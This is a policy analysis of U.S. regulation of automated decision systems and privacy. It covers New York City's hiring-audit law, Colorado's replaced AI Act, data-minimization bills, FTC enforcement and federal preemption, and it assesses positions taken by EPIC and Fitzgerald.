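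Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that mark. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, probably because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city was unlikely to notice a missing audit and its penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

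For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine, because each audit contains many ratios and the later sample was larger. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

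Even the good ratios are doubtful because the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio would drop to 0.64. Under this worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.80. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. Some audits did not use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator.

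The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, so applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

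These studies measured compliance and did not compare hiring before and after the law, so they cannot show whether discrimination fell. They do show that an audit requirement achieves little when employers decide whether it applies and nobody collects the results. EPIC's model would fix much of the problem through wider coverage, a central repository and automatic reports to the regulator.

Requiring employers to stop using software that fails an audit could give them more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the scorecard doesn't say who chooses or pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that passed tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors.

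### Industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, supports part of EPIC's program. Speaking for the group in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) told Illinois senators that companies should assess high-risk systems but should not have to hire outside auditors. She said that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that standards are still in development, so the quality of audits may vary greatly.

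New York's experience supports her view. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors have begun to fill the gap with criteria such as those in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which extend Local Law 144 audits beyond a company's ratios to its governance and risk assessment. Pensyl would instead have companies assess themselves, which is where box-checking is most likely. A better response to immature standards would be for a regulator to write the criteria first and then phase in the audits.

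Pensyl also warned that outside auditors may need to see trade secrets and personal data, and that giving them access to the system could create security risks. The scorecard lets companies keep trade secrets out of public disclosures, but they can't withhold other information just by calling it "proprietary" or "confidential." This exception keeps trade secrets from competitors, though auditors could still see them. Confidentiality agreements could address most of the remaining risk, as they do when accountants examine a company's books.

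Tobin-Miyaji cites the California privacy agency's estimate that risk assessments under its November 2024 draft would cost a firm $6,768 in the first year, and adds that many firms already do similar work under other laws. The estimate excludes the independent yearly audits that the scorecard requires. She also opposes exemptions based on size, arguing that small, low-risk uses need only light assessments. Even so, an employer who wrote a spreadsheet formula in an afternoon to rank applicants would probably delete it before paying thousands of dollars to assess it, and would then rank them by instinct without any audit.

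### Colorado drops the testing and keeps the notices

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to EPIC's model than New York's law did, but it never took effect. It would have required deployers to run risk management programs and to assess high-risk systems every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. The law that replaced it in May 2026 dropped both requirements, along with the duty of care and reports to the attorney general.

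It still requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, and it gives them some rights after a bad result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the details, which fall short of the scorecard in several places:

| Right | EPIC's scorecard | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Early enough to opt out | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
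| Explanation | For any result of a consequential use | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction | Any incorrect or incomplete personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not the system's opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On request | After an adverse outcome, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Opt-out | For any consequential use, without penalty | None in this law |

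A separate Colorado privacy law lets consumers opt out of some automated decisions, but it probably doesn't help job applicants, because it defines consumers as people acting in a personal or household capacity.

The 2026 law improves on the scorecard by defining human review. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's output, and may not simply defer to it. But the phrase "commercially reasonable" gives companies an obvious excuse to refuse a review. EPIC also objected that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. The law exempts ordinary spreadsheets too, so the employer with the formula would owe his applicants nothing.

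The loss of testing matters more, because individual rights can't replace it. A rejected applicant in Colorado may learn that a hiring tool penalized a gap in her employment, and she may get the dates corrected. But she won't learn that the tool passes applicants from her group only 70% as often as those from another group, because this law no longer requires anyone to test for such differences.

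Congress could bring the testing back nationally through the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced in 2025. EPIC (2025) endorsed the bill that September and has supported the proposal since 2019. The bill would require transparency and accountability from companies that use automated systems for key decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and education.

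## Privacy law and enforcement by regulators and individuals

Fitzgerald's work on privacy law addresses what data companies may collect, whereas audits examine a system after a company has gathered the data to build it. Her work also addresses who enforces the rules, since a company can ignore a law if no regulator has the means to punish it and nobody else can sue.

### From tracking to scoring

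Fitzgerald linked privacy to automated decisions in her June 2022 testimony to Congress. Websites and apps record what people read, buy and search for. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, combine these records into profiles. Companies use many of the profiles for advertising, but they also feed some into secret algorithms that set interest rates or screen out job applicants. She proposed limiting data collection. Brokers would then have less detailed profiles to sell, and the algorithms would have less data to use.

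Fitzgerald's source for the claim about interest rates and jobs was another advocate's testimony. She had a better example by April 2026, when she wrote to Vermont legislators for EPIC (2026). Texas had sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025, alleging that they hid software in phone apps such as Life360 to collect people's locations and movements. Texas also alleges that insurers used the data to justify higher premiums. If Texas proves this, the case will illustrate every step of her argument.

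Limits on data collection do much less about systems that use information people provide for the decision itself. The employer with the spreadsheet, for example, needs the facts that go into his formula, so a privacy law would not change the formula, even if its penalty for months out of work is unfair. The law would do more about the insurers that, as Fitzgerald told Congress, fed patients' car ownership and property records into algorithms to predict their health.

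### The soccer app and the map app

Most American privacy law relies on notice and choice, which lets a company use data in any way that its privacy policy discloses. In her *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, given to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Fitzgerald says that every soccer league her eight-year-old joins requires her to download a new app to see the schedule. The app has no "disagree" button, so if the terms let the company train AI on her data, she must accept that or her son can't play.

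Many privacy laws have data minimization sections that change little. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill for a national privacy law, would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed. Maryland's law, which Fitzgerald prefers, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary to provide the specific product or service the person requested. It allows the collection of sensitive data, such as health information, only when strictly necessary.

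The soccer app's owner could list "scheduling, advertising and AI training" as its purposes under the SECURE Data Act and collect data for all three. Maryland's rule would let it collect what it needs to show the schedule and require it to justify anything more. Fitzgerald's letter to Vermont gives the example of a map app, which needs a driver's location to give directions but doesn't need to sell it. Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a law based on disclosed purposes, has called that approach an "exploitable standard."

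Clearer consent requests would help only a little. At the June hearing, Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, called for a "blatant opt-in" before companies share data. Her Republican colleague Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes," according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

Maryland's rule is open to dispute about what a person has requested, particularly in advertising. Someone who looks at sneakers in an online shop hasn't asked to see them advertised on other websites, so a strict reading would forbid those ads. The Vermont draft that Fitzgerald backed allowed them unless the person opted out. It also let shops use non-sensitive data to advertise to their own customers, and it didn't restrict ads based only on a page's content. It banned ads based on tracking people across many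 websites. This is a sensible compromise, but it shows that the "necessary for the service" standard needs a list of exceptions to settle every case.

### When an audit needs the data

EPIC's proposed privacy rules can interfere with the bias tests it also proposes. To test whether its score rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, a tenant-screening company needs to know applicants' race. But a rule that allows only data strictly necessary for the requested service would seem to forbid asking, since nobody has to state their race to rent an apartment. Not asking makes bias harder to measure. In New York City's hiring audits, missing data on race and sex made many of the published ratios unreliable.

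The company could instead estimate race from names and addresses, but it would be making an error-prone guess about a sensitive trait for every applicant. Fitzgerald argued in 2022 that ordinary data can become sensitive when companies use it to infer such traits. A better law would let companies ask applicants to volunteer their race, if the companies store the answers separately and use them only for testing. Vermont's new privacy law has a narrow exception for using data internally to correct bias in profiling, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

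EPIC's scorecard would have companies delete training data within two years, although they must keep the results of assessments and audits for five. If a developer trained a hiring model in 2026 and deleted the data in 2028, an auditor could still test the model on current applicants in 2029 and find that it passed one group only 70% as often as another. But the auditor would have trouble finding out why. The training data might have included few people from the group with the lower pass rate, or it might have reflected the prejudices of past managers. A rejected applicant who sued would lack the same evidence.

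Keeping all the training data would also be risky because, as Fitzgerald points out, thieves can't steal data that a company doesn't have. A legislature could require developers to keep a detailed statistical description of the data and leave a sealed sample with an independent custodian, who would release it only for an audit or a lawsuit.

### What the FTC can punish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal regulator of consumer privacy, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Both definitions can apply to AI, though neither mentions it.

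Fitzgerald told Congress in 2022 that the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense. The company must first violate an existing order or a formal rule, and the FTC needs a lengthy process to issue either. She also argued that the FTC's cases often depend on a company having broken a promise. Flo Health, which makes a fertility-tracking app, settled with the FTC in 2021 over allegations that it had shared users' health information with outside firms, including Facebook and Google, after promising to keep it private. Fitzgerald said no federal law would have expressly prohibited the sharing if Flo had disclosed it in its privacy policy.

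EPIC tried to use both of the FTC's powers in November 2019, when it filed a complaint about HireVue, whose video-interview software scored job applicants partly by analyzing their faces. EPIC alleged that HireVue deceived applicants by denying that it used facial recognition, and that its secret scoring was unfair. In January 2021 HireVue said it had stopped analyzing faces. The complaint may have contributed to that decision, but the FTC never announced a case, so other vendors got no guidance from the agency on what the law required.

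The FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers as a result. It called the practice unfair because Rite Aid hadn't taken reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

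The Rite Aid case suggests that Fitzgerald was too pessimistic about regulators needing a broken promise before they can act, since the face-recognition charge was based on unfairness. Her complaint about fines holds up better, because Rite Aid paid none. The order also came more than three years after the company had stopped using the system.

In 2022 Fitzgerald asked Congress to let the FTC fine first-time offenders and to give it more power to write rules. The privacy bill then before Congress would have created a privacy bureau inside the FTC, which she called "a step in the right direction" if Congress funded it adequately. EPIC prefers a separate data protection agency, which could hire specialists and would not have to divide its attention between privacy and mergers. But if the president chose the agency's leaders, as seems likely, its policies could change as quickly as the FTC's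 have.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children. That December, it canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right that a policy statement can't preempt state law by itself, though a court might accept the statement's argument.

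### Letting people sue

A private right of action would make enforcement depend less on who runs an agency. Fitzgerald told Congress that online data collection is too vast "for one entity—or even 50 entities—to regulate," and that without private lawsuits, companies may break the law because they don't expect to get caught. She also wanted *statutory damages*, fixed sums that violators owe without proof of a financial loss. Few people could put a price on the sale of their location history, and a tenant rejected because of a wrong score can rarely show how much she lost.

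Congress has set such sums before, including damages of $2,500 in a 1988 law on video rental records and up to $500 per violation in a law on telemarketing calls. Fitzgerald noted that these amounts are small in an individual case but a powerful incentive in a large one. A video service that unlawfully disclosed the records of a million customers could owe $2.5 billion at $2,500 each.

Businesses fear private suits because the damages can add up to large totals. When Vermont passed a privacy law that does not allow such suits, National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026) told plaintiffs' lawyers that they would not get to use the law "to abuse businesses." An Illinois case offers some evidence for the fear. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's highest court held that a company violates the Illinois biometric privacy law each time it unlawfully scans a worker's fingerprint.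 The restaurant chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers.

Illinois responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery, normally $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. At those rates, 9,500 workers could claim between $9.5 million and $47.5 million, which a company would still take seriously. The case therefore supports limiting damages rather than abolishing private suits.

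Businesses often ask for a right to cure as well. The SECURE Data Act would require the FTC and state attorneys general to give a violator written notice and 45 days to fix the problem before they could act. This is reasonable when a privacy policy lacks a contact address, but it makes little sense for conduct like that alleged against Allstate, Fitzgerald's example, because a company can't take back location data after insurers have used it. A company that expects a warning before any enforcement also has little reason to comply until the warning arrives.

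### What Fitzgerald will trade

Fitzgerald has accepted bills that lack much of this. Her positions on four texts show what she is willing to give up:

| Bill | Limits data to the requested service? | Private lawsuits? | Her position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, without statutory damages | Support | Passed committee 53 to 2; never became law |
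| Vermont S.71, April 2026 draft | Yes, with exceptions | No | Support | Legislators replaced it |
| Vermont S.71, final version | No | No | Oppose | Signed June 16, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2028 |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | No | No | Oppose | Not passed |

The 2022 bill would have overridden many state privacy laws. Fitzgerald later explained that EPIC disagreed with that part but thought the bill's rules were largely stronger than existing state rules. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy lawyer said that some lawmakers from California and other states helped defeat past federal bills because they opposed giving up their own states' laws.

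In Vermont, Governor Phil Scott vetoed a 2024 privacy bill that allowed some private suits. Fitzgerald called the removal of such suits from the April 2026 draft "a massive concession." She wrote that a law without strong enforcement "is merely a suggestion," and that the state's attorney general had admitted lacking the resources to enforce this one. She still supported the draft because it limited data collection and banned the sale of sensitive data. More than 100 businesses and professional associations objected that the draft went "beyond regional norms" and would "unreasonably limit e-commerce," Wells-Spackman reported for VTDigger.

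Legislators then adopted a version of S.71 close to Connecticut's law, which ties limits on data collection to the purposes companies disclose and allows the sale of sensitive data with consent. On May 28, Fitzgerald and Consumer Reports urged senators to reject the bill. "Passing S.71 is actually worse than passing nothing at all," Fitzgerald wrote, because it would give Vermonters "the illusion of privacy" (quoted in EPIC, 2026). EPIC added that the bill would undermine the state's protections for children and that lobbyists would use it as a model for a weak federal law.

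This seems an inaccurate description of what the law does for Vermonters. They had no general privacy law before, and from 2028 they will be able to see and delete their data and opt out of its use in important automated decisions. Where feasible, they will also be able to question the result of such a decision and learn the reason for it. Companies that use profiling for these decisions must assess its impact. If the law conflicts with the state's child-protection code, the more protective rule applies. The attorney general may offer violators 60 days to fix a problem but doesn't have to, and that option expires in mid-2029.

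EPIC's claim makes more sense as a prediction that a weak law will prevent a stronger one. But Connecticut has amended its privacy law several times, and Fitzgerald told Congress that Virginia, whose law EPIC had graded F, later banned the sale of some sensitive data. Vermont's legislature also said it would consider allowing private lawsuits if the attorney general didn't get enough money to enforce the law. Weak laws can evidently be strengthened, although few states have adopted the limits on data collection that Fitzgerald considers essential.

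Both bills she supported include those limits, and neither bill she opposed does. This suggests that she values them more than private lawsuits or protecting state law. But the bills also differed in other ways, and she hasn't published a ranking of these priorities.

### One national rule or many

The SECURE Data Act would displace all state laws "relating to" its provisions, which is among the broadest wording Congress can use. States could not exceed the bill's protections, so Maryland would lose its stricter limits. Fitzgerald said once that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law, and another time that it was weaker than "nearly every one" of the industry-backed state laws. If even the milder claim is right, many people would lose protections they already have. She noted that the bill would not require companies to honor a one-click browser setting against targeted ads and data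 sales, while 80 million Americans live in states that do.

Supporters emphasize the problems with having many different state laws. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said that state laws confuse businesses and leave people in other states without protection. Ashli Watts, president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the hearing that small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). A small online shop can't easily hire a lawyer to compare more than 20 laws, and about half the states still have no general privacy law.

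Fitzgerald replied that a strong federal floor would also produce fairly uniform rules, because a company that met it would already comply with most state laws. She listed eight federal privacy laws that let states go further and said that no wave of state laws had followed. One of them, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, supports her point less than she suggests because it blocks state rules on several subjects. Her argument also depends on Congress setting the floor high. If Congress made the SECURE Data Act's current rules a floor, people in states without a privacy law would gain some rights and nobody would lose any, but businesses would still face different state laws.

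The bill has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since April. In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small." The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

### Federal preemption of state AI laws

The dispute over state AI laws has followed a similar pattern. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." As of November 29, Congress had not passed one, so state AI laws remained in force unless a court blocked them.

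The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill itself would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers and apply their general laws.

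This could stop a state from requiring the company that sells a resume-screening model to have it audited, depending on how broadly courts read "developer." The state could still require an audit from the retailer that uses the model, but the retailer may know little about how the developer built it.

On November 19, Trahan published a summary that calls for a federal floor instead, which would let states keep more protective laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of that version. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. If federal law required developers to publish their own test results and a state required a confidential outside audit, the state's rule would make testing more independent but give the public less information. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting states add any requirement that a company can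 meet while obeying federal law.
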